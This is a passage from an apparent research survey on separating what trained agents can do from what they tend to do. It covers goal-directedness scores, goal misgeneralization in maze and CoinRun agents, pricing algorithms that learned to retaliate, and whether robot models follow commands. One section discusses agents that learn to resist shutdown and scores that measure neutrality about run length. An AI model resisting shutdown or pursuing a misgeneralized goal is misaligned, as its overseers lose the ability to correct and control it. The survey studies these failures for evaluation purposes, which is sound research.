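A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it, since neither result looks accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. This would assume that agents don't aim for what they dislike, which is the sort of assumption the theorem requires.

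MEG allows for any level of competence, but it assumes that mistakes become rarer the more utility they lose, at a rate set by β. An agent with a systematic bias may not fit this pattern. The predicted behaviour also depends only on β multiplied by the utility, so a mouse that cares twice as much about cheese as another but is half as good at acting on it gets the same score. This is deliberate, because the units of utility are arbitrary, but it means that a tester can't tell from a MEG of 0.19 whether the mouse has a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese.

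The score also depends on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind blowing towards it. MEG for the true reward was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three, although both policies were optimal. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Difficulty can also lower such measures by causing mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids, on grids with more obstacles, and when it was further from the goal.

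Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that MEG confuses being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the grid, the mouse's actions can't affect whether it gets any, so it scores zero even if cheese is its goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the tester describes the agent and its goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that there is none. They also point out that any agent with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if the tester counts the agent's own actions as its goal, as the left-turning agent would if the goal were turning left.

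### Counting goals, or adjusting for ability

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines goal-directedness without assuming a particular goal. It compares picking a policy completely at random with picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell which procedure produced a policy. If the classifier gives a 90% chance that the policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In another version, the reward functions give almost no reward in most situations, which favours policies that plan far ahead.

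At a single junction with two dead ends, half of all random policies turn left, and so do half of the policies that are optimal for a random reward. A policy that turns left therefore has a ratio of 1, which is no evidence of a goal, but its MEG for reaching the left arm is 0.69, the maximum. The sampling method protects against choosing a goal to match the behaviour. But an agent needs more competence to score well on it than on MEG, because its policy must be close to optimal for some reward. A clumsy agent with a clear goal could easily score poorly. The method also can't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it, since the random rewards are as likely to be negative as positive.

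It is also unclear whether the classifiers measure what Xu and Rivera intended. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. In a simulated taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the policy's rating hardly changed. They call their results on this game inconclusive.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackle ability directly. They measure a system's skills on separate subtasks, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compare that with what it does:

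goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose a maze agent finds the cheese in 50% of mazes, random wandering finds it in 10%, and the agent's measured skills should be enough for 90%. Its score is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5. When Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with building blocks, most did not fully use their skills, especially when they had to gather information.

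This method comes closest to separating inability from unwillingness, but its tests relied on language. The researchers could tell a model to only estimate a block's height, while a maze agent would need mazes built to isolate each skill. The method also assumes that the agent does its best on the subtasks. If the maze agent held back on those too, the tester might estimate its achievable success at 60% instead of 90%, which would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.8.

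## What do changed environments reveal about a trained agent?

A maze agent's only input is a picture of the maze, so a tester can influence its behaviour only by changing the maze. The most useful changes separate things that always went together in training. If the cheese was always in the top right corner, an agent that learned to find the cheese and one that learned to find the corner will behave identically until the tester moves the cheese.

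Experiments like this became well known in 2022 under the name "goal misgeneralization". An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something its designers didn't reward.

### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

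The agent sometimes touched the coin, which might have meant that it had a weak tendency to seek it. To check, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent hit the coin more often than that. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it was hitting the coin only by accident.

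It was also unclear whether the agent, instead of seeking the coin, was running to the right or heading for the end wall, where the coin had always been during training. Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "run to the right" describes its behavior better. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

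Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels largely prevented the problem. But Langosco and colleagues trained new agents for that comparison, so the result doesn't show that the original agent could have gone for the coin.

### Useless shields and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues produced a similar result by changing only the episode length. Their agents moved around a 14-by-14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gained one point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappeared. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth having.

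In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, after which shields are useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour fell somewhere between "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always collect shields". Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, as one would expect if they were not seeking shields.

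Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner as its losses grew, although it could observe those losses.

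In a control test, Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the misleading partner, the agent still got round the obstacles and reached one sphere after another. It scored far worse than a random policy, whereas an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero. Getting the order wrong so consistently takes some skill. A tester who knew only that the agent had failed both times might have blamed the same weakness for both failures.

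The test with the misleading partner doesn't show that the agent could have found the right order without help. That matters because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task, meaning that it can be quickly tuned to do it. A test with no partner would check more directly whether the agent can explore on its own.

### Varying difficulty and incentive separately

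All these experiments change what the agent might be aiming for without making the task much harder. A fuller experiment would also vary the difficulty separately, to show which change affects the agent more. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, it would vary both demands and incentives, with learned cues counting as incentives.

Suppose a tester runs two agents in four kinds of maze. The invented numbers below show how often each agent reaches the cheese.

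| | Agent A, cheese in corner | Agent A, cheese elsewhere | Agent B, cheese in corner | Agent B, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few junctions | 96% | 14% | 95% | 91% |
| Many junctions | 90% | 10% | 41% | 37% |

Moving the cheese lowers agent A's average success from 93% to 12%, while adding junctions lowers it only from 55% to 50%. Agent A copes with complicated mazes but seems to go for the corner rather than the cheese. For agent B, moving the cheese lowers the average only from 68% to 64%, while adding junctions lowers it from 93% to 39%. It seems to go for the cheese wherever it is but struggles with complicated mazes.

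The tester should also record where agent A ends up, because the agent might break down whenever a maze looks unfamiliar, as the agent with the upside-down view did. If agent A reaches the empty corner in 90% of the mazes, it hasn't broken down, but it may have learned to reach only that corner. The tester could look for an object that draws the agent to other squares, or try to send it to them by editing the network's internal activity.

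Langosco and colleagues used a method that may help when the tester doesn't know which square to check. It compares how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. On artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a 99.99% chance that paths to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, but only a 7% chance for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

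All four kinds of maze are necessary because difficulty and incentive can interact. A third agent might find the cheese in 95% of simple mazes and 90% of complicated ones when it is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent might find it in 90% of simple mazes but only 35% of complicated ones, perhaps because it goes to the corner when the search takes too long. A tester who changed one thing at a time would miss this drop. Shah and colleagues tested the upside-down view and the misleading partner separately, so they could not have detected such an effect either.

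### Later maze experiments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines which environments can separate two goals. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the substitute goal (reach the corner) is also best for the intended one (reach the cheese). Training on such levels can't discourage an agent from pursuing the substitute goal.

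A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely on 1% of its training levels loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and training may stop before it corrects so small a loss. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents with ordinary training kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% of levels with the cheese outside the dish was enough. The failing agents scored well on the substitute goal, which rules out general incompetence as the cause.

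In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or one kind and then another, such as a red cross followed by a black diamond. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In each episode they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

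If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right 89.73% of the time, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects. Agents were also still attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. This suggests that a propensity can outlast the training that produced it, so a tester who knows only the latest training goal may miss it.

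Brown and Young's agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so neither result is strong evidence about agents in general. An agent that reaches neither object is also hard to interpret, because it may not be pursuing either one or may be unable to reach them.

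### Forcing a price cut

A tester can also make an agent do something it wouldn't normally do, rather than change its environment, then return control and watch what it does next. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this with pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two RL programs competed in a simulated market, each choosing from 15 prices and seeing only the prices both had charged in the previous period. After much trial and error, their profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

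Neither program undercut the other, and there are two likely explanations, either of which would produce the same high prices. The programs may not have learned that a price cut brings in customers, or they may have learned that a cut is unprofitable because the rival will respond.

Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' behavior had stabilized, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. Across 1,000 sessions, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs went below the imposed price, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their old prices.

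To test whether the programs could learn to compete, Calvano and colleagues trained others that could not retaliate or had little reason to. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits. So did programs that gave little weight to the future. When each period's profit counted only 35% as much as the previous one's, the 85% figure fell to 16%, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from having to round prices to the permitted steps. The learning method can therefore find competitive prices, so a simple failure to learn is a poor explanation for the high ones.

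The forced price cut revealed a tendency to retaliate that would seldom show in normal play, because neither program had reason to start a price war. The researchers could also have looked up this response in each program's strategy, which is a table with 225 entries, one for every pair of previous prices. A neural network that works from camera images has no such table, so forcing it into an unusual situation may be the only practical way to see what it does there.

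### Separate scores for usefulness and neutrality

Research on shutdown uses separate scores for what an agent achieves and what it tends to choose. An agent that collects more reward by running longer may learn to resist being switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to be neutral about how long they run, and tests the idea in small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. Pressing the button gives the agent time to reach more valuable coins.

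They give each policy π two scores:

usefulness(π) = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

neutrality(π) = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Here l is the length of a run, P(l) is how often the policy produces runs of that length, and C is the value of the coins it collects. E(C | l) is the average value it collects in runs of length l, and the maximum is the most any policy could collect in that time. Both sums are over all possible lengths. With one button there are two lengths, so each score is at most 1.

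The following invented policies show how the scores can differ:

| What the agent does | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button, then collects all it can | 1.00 | 0 |
| Presses it half the time and always collects all it can | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Presses it half the time and always collects half of what it can | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Presses it 90% of the time; collects all it can in long runs, half in short ones | 0.95 | 0.47 |

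Usefulness compares each run only with others of the same length, because a simple count of coins would favour the agent that always presses the button. The third row shows why neutrality isn't enough on its own. An agent that hits the button half the time gets the maximum neutrality score, but it may just be bad at steering. Bad steering is a much less likely explanation if the agent also has a high usefulness score.

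Thornley and colleagues say that an agent prefers one option to another only if it would always choose the first. An agent that chooses randomly between lengths therefore has no preference between them by definition, and the score doesn't measure what happens inside the network.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks. They trained agents by two methods, using a reward that shrinks each time an agent repeats a run length. On 200 new grids, the two sets of agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because some randomness kept them from memorising the training grids. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents trained this way as near-optimal on both measures, which seems to overstate their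 results on the new grids. If an agent behaved the same way in every grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time.

### Trying a hundred times

Many trained policies choose their actions partly at random, so a tester can run the same maze repeatedly and look for rare successes. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its tries will succeed at least once in 100 independent tries with probability

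1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 2% describes what the agent tends to do, and the 87% describes what somebody could get from it by running it 100 times and keeping the best result. That person must be able to recognise a success and tolerate the failures, which is easy in a simulated maze but not with a robot that might break something on the first attempt.

The 87% also means little until the tester knows how often success happens by chance. If an agent moving at random gets through the maze on 2% of its tries, it also has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and the trained agent has shown no skill. If the chance rate is 1%, the random agent's probability is still 63%. One hundred tries can't reliably separate these rates, because the tester would expect two successes from one agent and one from the other. With 10,000 tries, the tester would expect 200 and 100, with typical random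 variation of about 14 and 10, so the difference would be clear. Langosco and colleagues calculated a chance baseline for an invisible coin, and Shah and colleagues used a randomly moving agent as theirs.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation will repeat itself exactly in an unchanging maze. If it succeeds in 2% of mazes, running it a hundred more times in one it failed will produce only failures.

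### Abilities that no test calls for

If none of the test mazes contains a door, the tests won't show whether the agent can open one. Tests can miss propensities in the same way. A tester who used only 25-step episodes would have had little reason to suspect that Shah and colleagues' agents would keep collecting shields they didn't need. More varied environments help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 environments. Brown and Young's 276 pairs cover only objects that differ in colour and shape, and never include three objects at once.

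A program can do some of the searching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then train it on those. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, these methods taught agents to go for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere. When every original level had the cheese in the corner, the program could find levels that distinguished going for the cheese from going to the corner only if it could create them by editing existing ones.

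The search also depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. In a more complex maze with keys and chests, a poor estimate led one of the methods to do worse than ordinary training. An evaluator could use a similar search to find revealing test levels, but a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score would show only that a better policy exists, not that this agent could have followed it.

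## Does a robot that accepts commands actually follow them?

A tester can tell some robots what to do in words, but the methods that work on chatbots may not work on them. Such a robot usually runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a typed command, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements. Developers usually start with a network that already relates pictures to text, then train it to imitate demonstrations of the commanded tasks.

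A vision-language-action model may carry out its usual task regardless of the command. It can therefore succeed without following the command, or fail at a commanded task that it is able to do.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four main suites, each with ten tasks, are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The best VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time, but the tests repeat the training tasks with the objects in almost the same places.

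### Nonsense and changed commands

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a robot arm's command, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", with strings such as "xxx". The arm made nearly the same movements as before. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place. *LIBERO-PRO* gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how typical they are.

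Their benchmark also had a fault, which Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. In the tests with reworded commands or changed tasks, the released code took the command from a file name, so the model received the old command but was scored on the new task. It is unclear whether the fault affected the nonsense demonstration.

After correcting the fault, Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded on 11% to 53% of the changed tasks, depending on the suite, compared with 92% to 99% of the original ones. To check that the commands were arriving and the tasks were possible, they wrote a simple program that read the object's name from the command and had access to the location of everything. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the changed Object tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5.

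*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying the object layout, camera angle, starting position of the arm, wording of the command, lighting, background and image noise. Rewording the command lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest of the seven drops, while moving the camera lowered it by 62.

Small effects from rewording are weak evidence that a robot ignores its commands, because a robot that understood them perfectly would also be unaffected. A command that requires a different action is a better test. Fei and colleagues, for example, changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task.

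### Scenes that give the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on images alone. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received commands. This shows that the commands were almost redundant, but not that the second model ignored them, because the two models were trained separately.

Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

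I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ is the command and a is the action. The left side is how much the action reveals about the command once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the command is given the image alone. If every scene in the training data comes with only one task, the right side is zero, so the command adds no information and the model has no need to learn to use it. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, the right side is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

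In LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has one task, and a model that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone succeeded at least 86% of the time. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, and the images-only model succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what we would expect from a robot that does one of the ten tasks without being told which. With commands, the success rate was 97.4%.

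Models trained with commands show a similar pattern when the command is blank. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, report these success rates for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA:

| Model and command | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, correct command | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank command | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
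| π0.5, correct command | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5, blank command | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found similar results for OpenVLA-OFT on Object and Goal, though π0.5 did worse in their tests, with 31.6% on Object. They conclude that VLAs need language only when the scene leaves the task unclear. This doesn't fit well with their result for SmolVLA, a smaller model, which fell from 89.2% to zero on Object with a blank command, although each of those scenes has only one task.

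### Reacting to a command without obeying it

These results seem to conflict with *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), which found that commands have a strong influence. Wulff and Cangelosi gave 10,000 recorded moments from the Long suite to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with the command corrupted in one of five ways. They then copied internal activity from a run with the correct command into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

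Both models reacted strongly to blank commands and to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". They reacted little to reworded commands or to commands that named absent objects. The π0.5 result for reversed directions is less certain because the exact calculation and a faster approximation gave effects with opposite signs.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. No robot moved in Wulff and Cangelosi's study, and a command can change many small movements without changing where the bowl ends up. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large effect shows that the command influenced the predicted movement, but not that the model understood the command.

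A command can even lower a robot's success rate on tasks it can do without one. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's commands into nine other languages. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 76.0% of the time with Chinese commands, compared with the 98.2% that Fang and colleagues measured with no command. French and Spanish commands hardly affected its success rate on Object, but on the Goal suite its success rate was at most 15.2% with any translation. Language also mattered mainly at certain steps of each task, so an average over the whole task can hide its influence.

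In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) told six VLAs to fetch a different object from a familiar scene. SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and a third model still went to the place where the scene's original task had always taken them. SmolVLA had scored zero with blank commands in the other study. If the two studies' versions of SmolVLA are comparable, it needs a command to function but makes little use of what the command says.

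π0.5 and two related models usually did something else. They went to the place where the newly named object had stood in training, even though the object was now elsewhere. The command did change where the arm went, but it selected a remembered place and not the object in the picture.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after observing π0.5 in 381 trials with altered commands or scenes. In 69% of trials, it carried out a familiar routine, which was the scene's original task, another task from training or a mixture. It did roughly what the change required in 27% and nothing coherent in only 4%. In nine of these trials, they made a further change by swapping the named object with another and moving the other one 10 cm from the usual spot. The arm tracked the wrong object to its new position all nine times, so its vision and steering were working.

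Grant and colleagues give a simpler example of a command that has an effect for the wrong reason. π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 trials when the command was "do not" followed by the task.

### Habit or inability?

When a robot is told to do a new task but does its old one, the tester learns what it tends to do but not whether it could have done the new task. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of new, feasible commands for familiar scenes, and recorded separately whether the arm touched the named object and whether it finished the commanded task. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials, finished the commanded task in 13.2%, and completed the old task in 60.9%.

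They then removed the object that the old task used, leaving the new commands unchanged. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Many of the original failures were therefore probably due to the models' habit of doing the old task. This result isn't conclusive, because a scene with fewer objects may also be easier, and an arm that grabs at random is more likely to grab the right thing.

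Zhang and colleagues changed the network instead of the scene. In π0.5, the command can affect movement by two routes. One goes through the image, where the network can match a name to an object, and the other goes directly to the part that produces movements. In 200 trials in which the named object had swapped places with another, π0.5 reached for the named object 29 times. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, and blocking the route through the image lowered it to zero. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and π0.5 reached for the correct object in 199 of 200 trials.

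This is good evidence that π0.5 can sometimes locate a moved object, but that a tendency to go to the old place overrides this ability. Zhang and colleagues did no retraining, so the network can't have learned the skill during the experiment. In a wider test, strengthening the first route while suppressing the second raised the share of completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. The same blocks never made an older model, π0, reach the moved object, so its failure may be closer to an inability.

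Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, deal with the problem of one-task scenes by adding 59 new tasks to LIBERO's 40, each starting from exactly the same scene as an old one. If a scene has k tasks, a robot that ignores its command can succeed at most 1/k of the time on average, so with four tasks it can't do better than 25%. π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the old tasks and 21.4% of the new ones:

| What the new command changes | π0.5's success rate |
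|---|---|
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 31.7% |
| The kind of object to move | 29.3% |
| Which of two similar objects to move | 11.0% |
| Where to put the object | 0% (260 trials) |

The last row shows that a failure can be weak evidence about capability. In 80 of those trials, the command changed a bowl's destination from a plate to the stove. Putting a bowl on the stove is one of the original Goal tasks, and π0.5 averaged 97% across those tasks. The model clearly has the skill in one scene, but these trials don't show whether it could use that skill in another.

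### Checks to run before giving instructions

Before using commands to test what a robot can do, the tester should check that the commands work. The tester should first record the exact text that reaches the model, to catch faults like the one in Zhou and colleagues' code. An even better check is to write a simple program that completes the task by reading the same text, as Chen and colleagues did.

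The tester can then run four tests, always starting from the same scene:

| Command | What the robot does | What this shows about capability | What this shows about propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several different feasible tasks | Each task as commanded | It can do these tasks here | It tends to follow these commands here |
| Several different feasible tasks | Its usual task every time | It can do the usual task; the others remain unknown | It tends to do the usual task despite the command |
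| Blank | Its usual task | It can do that task without being told | The scene is enough to set it off |
| Blank | Nothing useful | Little, since a blank may simply be unfamiliar | It depends on having some text |
| Nonsense | Its usual task | It can do that task without a meaningful command | It tends to act even when the text means nothing |
| An absent object | Reaches for something else | Little, since it may or may not have detected the absence | It tends to act on impossible commands |
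| An absent object | Stays still | It may be able to detect the absence, or it may have stalled | It tends not to act on this command |

The first test is the most important, but the commands must include some that the robot never practised in that scene. π0.5 would pass on the original Goal tasks, where it succeeds 98% of the time with the right command and 10% with a blank one. On Hou and Zhao's new commands for the Goal scene, it succeeded 30% of the time. It may have learned the ten original commands as labels for ten routines, which would be enough to pass on the original tasks but not for a test that relies on new instructions.

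Comparing the blank and nonsense tests helps separate the effect of having any text from the effect of its meaning. If a robot fails with a blank but succeeds with "xxx", it needs some text, but the text doesn't have to be meaningful. If it fails with both, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the missing meaning or the unusual input. Distinguishing the two requires a test with a different, meaningful command.

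The test with an absent object also needs a comparison. If the robot stays still when told to fetch a teapot that isn't there, the tester should put a teapot in the scene and repeat the command. If the robot now fetches it, a failure to understand the word wasn't why it stayed still before. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes commands involving absent objects in a benchmark where the correct response is not to act. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) runs such commands twice, adding a request the second time to check that the task makes sense and to stop if it doesn't. If a robot stops only the second time, it can detect the problem but doesn't normally act on it. If it never stops, it may have missed the problem, or its training may have included no examples of refusing.

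If a robot passes all four tests and later fails a command, the tester has much better grounds for concluding that it lacks the skill. The same tests could be adapted for humanoid controllers that take a goal or a reward as input instead of words.

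## Can a goal input stand in for an instruction?

Goal-conditioned policies take the desired outcome as an input, so a tester can tell them what to do without words. The goal might be a square in a maze or a pose for a robot, and changing it works roughly like giving a chatbot a new instruction.

Suppose the maze agent had learned to go to whichever square the tester chose. The tester could run it 100 times from the same place, choose a different square each time, and record which ones it reached. Those squares are within the agent's ability. A square it didn't reach is harder to interpret, because the square might be walled off, too hard to get to, or a goal the agent never learned to recognise. The tester should also check that the agent's destination changes with the goal, since some robots carry out their usual task whatever the command.

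In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) did a sweep like this with Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. They gave it 50 target poses, and it reached them 48% of the time. A larger version reached them 66% of the time. Agents trained separately for each pose succeeded 98% of the time, so physically impossible poses can't explain most of the failures. Meta Motivo may have lacked the necessary movements, or it may have had them and the goal input failed to trigger them.

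### Turning a reward into a command

Meta Motivo is a behavioural foundation model, a controller that its developers train without any particular task in mind. Users supply a task as a target pose, a recorded motion or a reward function, and the controller needs no further training. For instance, a user who wants the body to crouch can write a reward function that gives 1 when the hips are low and 0 otherwise.

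Meta Motivo does this with the forward-backward method. Its policy has an extra input z, the latent command, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody sets in advance. During training, the policy is run with many commands while two networks learn to describe the results. The forward network F summarises where the body will go if it takes action a in situation s and then follows command z. The backward network B summarises each situation s′ as a place to end up. Both produce lists of the same length. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products (written F · B) estimates how often the body will later be in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data, with later visits counting for less.

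visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

To predict the total reward, one multiplies the visits to each situation by the reward r there and adds up the results. F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum:

expected reward ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′)

The average is over situations stored from training. Training also pushes the policy to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z for every command z, so if the user enters z_r as the command, the policy chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. For a target pose, the command is B's output for that pose.

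This translation can lose part of the task. Suppose a building has four rooms and B has only two features, one for north (1) or south (−1) and one for east (1) or west (−1). A reward of 1 in the north-east room gives the command (1, 1) / 4 = (0.25, 0.25), which points to that room. A reward of 1 in both the north-east and south-west rooms gives ((1, 1) + (−1, −1)) / 4 = (0, 0), the same command as no reward. An agent that wanders when given this command may still be able to reach either room.

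Real controllers have many more features but the same kind of limit. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) say in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that these models give near-optimal behaviour only for rewards that are weighted sums of their features. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, describe the effect as a blurring of the reward, which loses spatial precision. They reduced the blurring by letting some features depend on a rough first translation of the task. This improved a simulated robot arm's goal-reaching by 15%, but gains elsewhere were moderate, so blurring was probably not the main limit in their tests.

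*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the forward-backward method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Simple rewards got the robot to walk at a chosen speed, sit, crouch and raise its arms. Adding two rewards together got it to walk backwards with its arms raised.

BFM-Zero calculates each command from a random sample of stored situations, so the same reward can produce different commands. In simulation, most repetitions with one of the movement rewards scored well, but a few scored very poorly. A tester who calculated only one command from that reward might have drawn an unlucky sample and wrongly reported that the system couldn't perform the movement.

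A better command can also succeed where the standard one fails. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and gave the robot the goal of standing on one leg. With the standard command, calculated from the target pose, the robot became unstable and hit something within five seconds. They then used a simulator to search for a better command, leaving the network unchanged, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

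### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

A tester can also use goals to find out what an agent has learned about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at goals with several steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to have each effect. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, that the agent can see everything relevant, and that it can get from any situation to any other.

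The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a maze contains a lever that sometimes opens a gate, and the tester wants to know whether the agent has learned how often. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now, then pull the lever 25 times and have the gate open at most k times, or it can turn right now, then pull the lever 25 times and have the gate open more than k times. The agent can influence the gate only by pulling the lever, so its first turn is effectively a bet on whether the gate will open more than k times.

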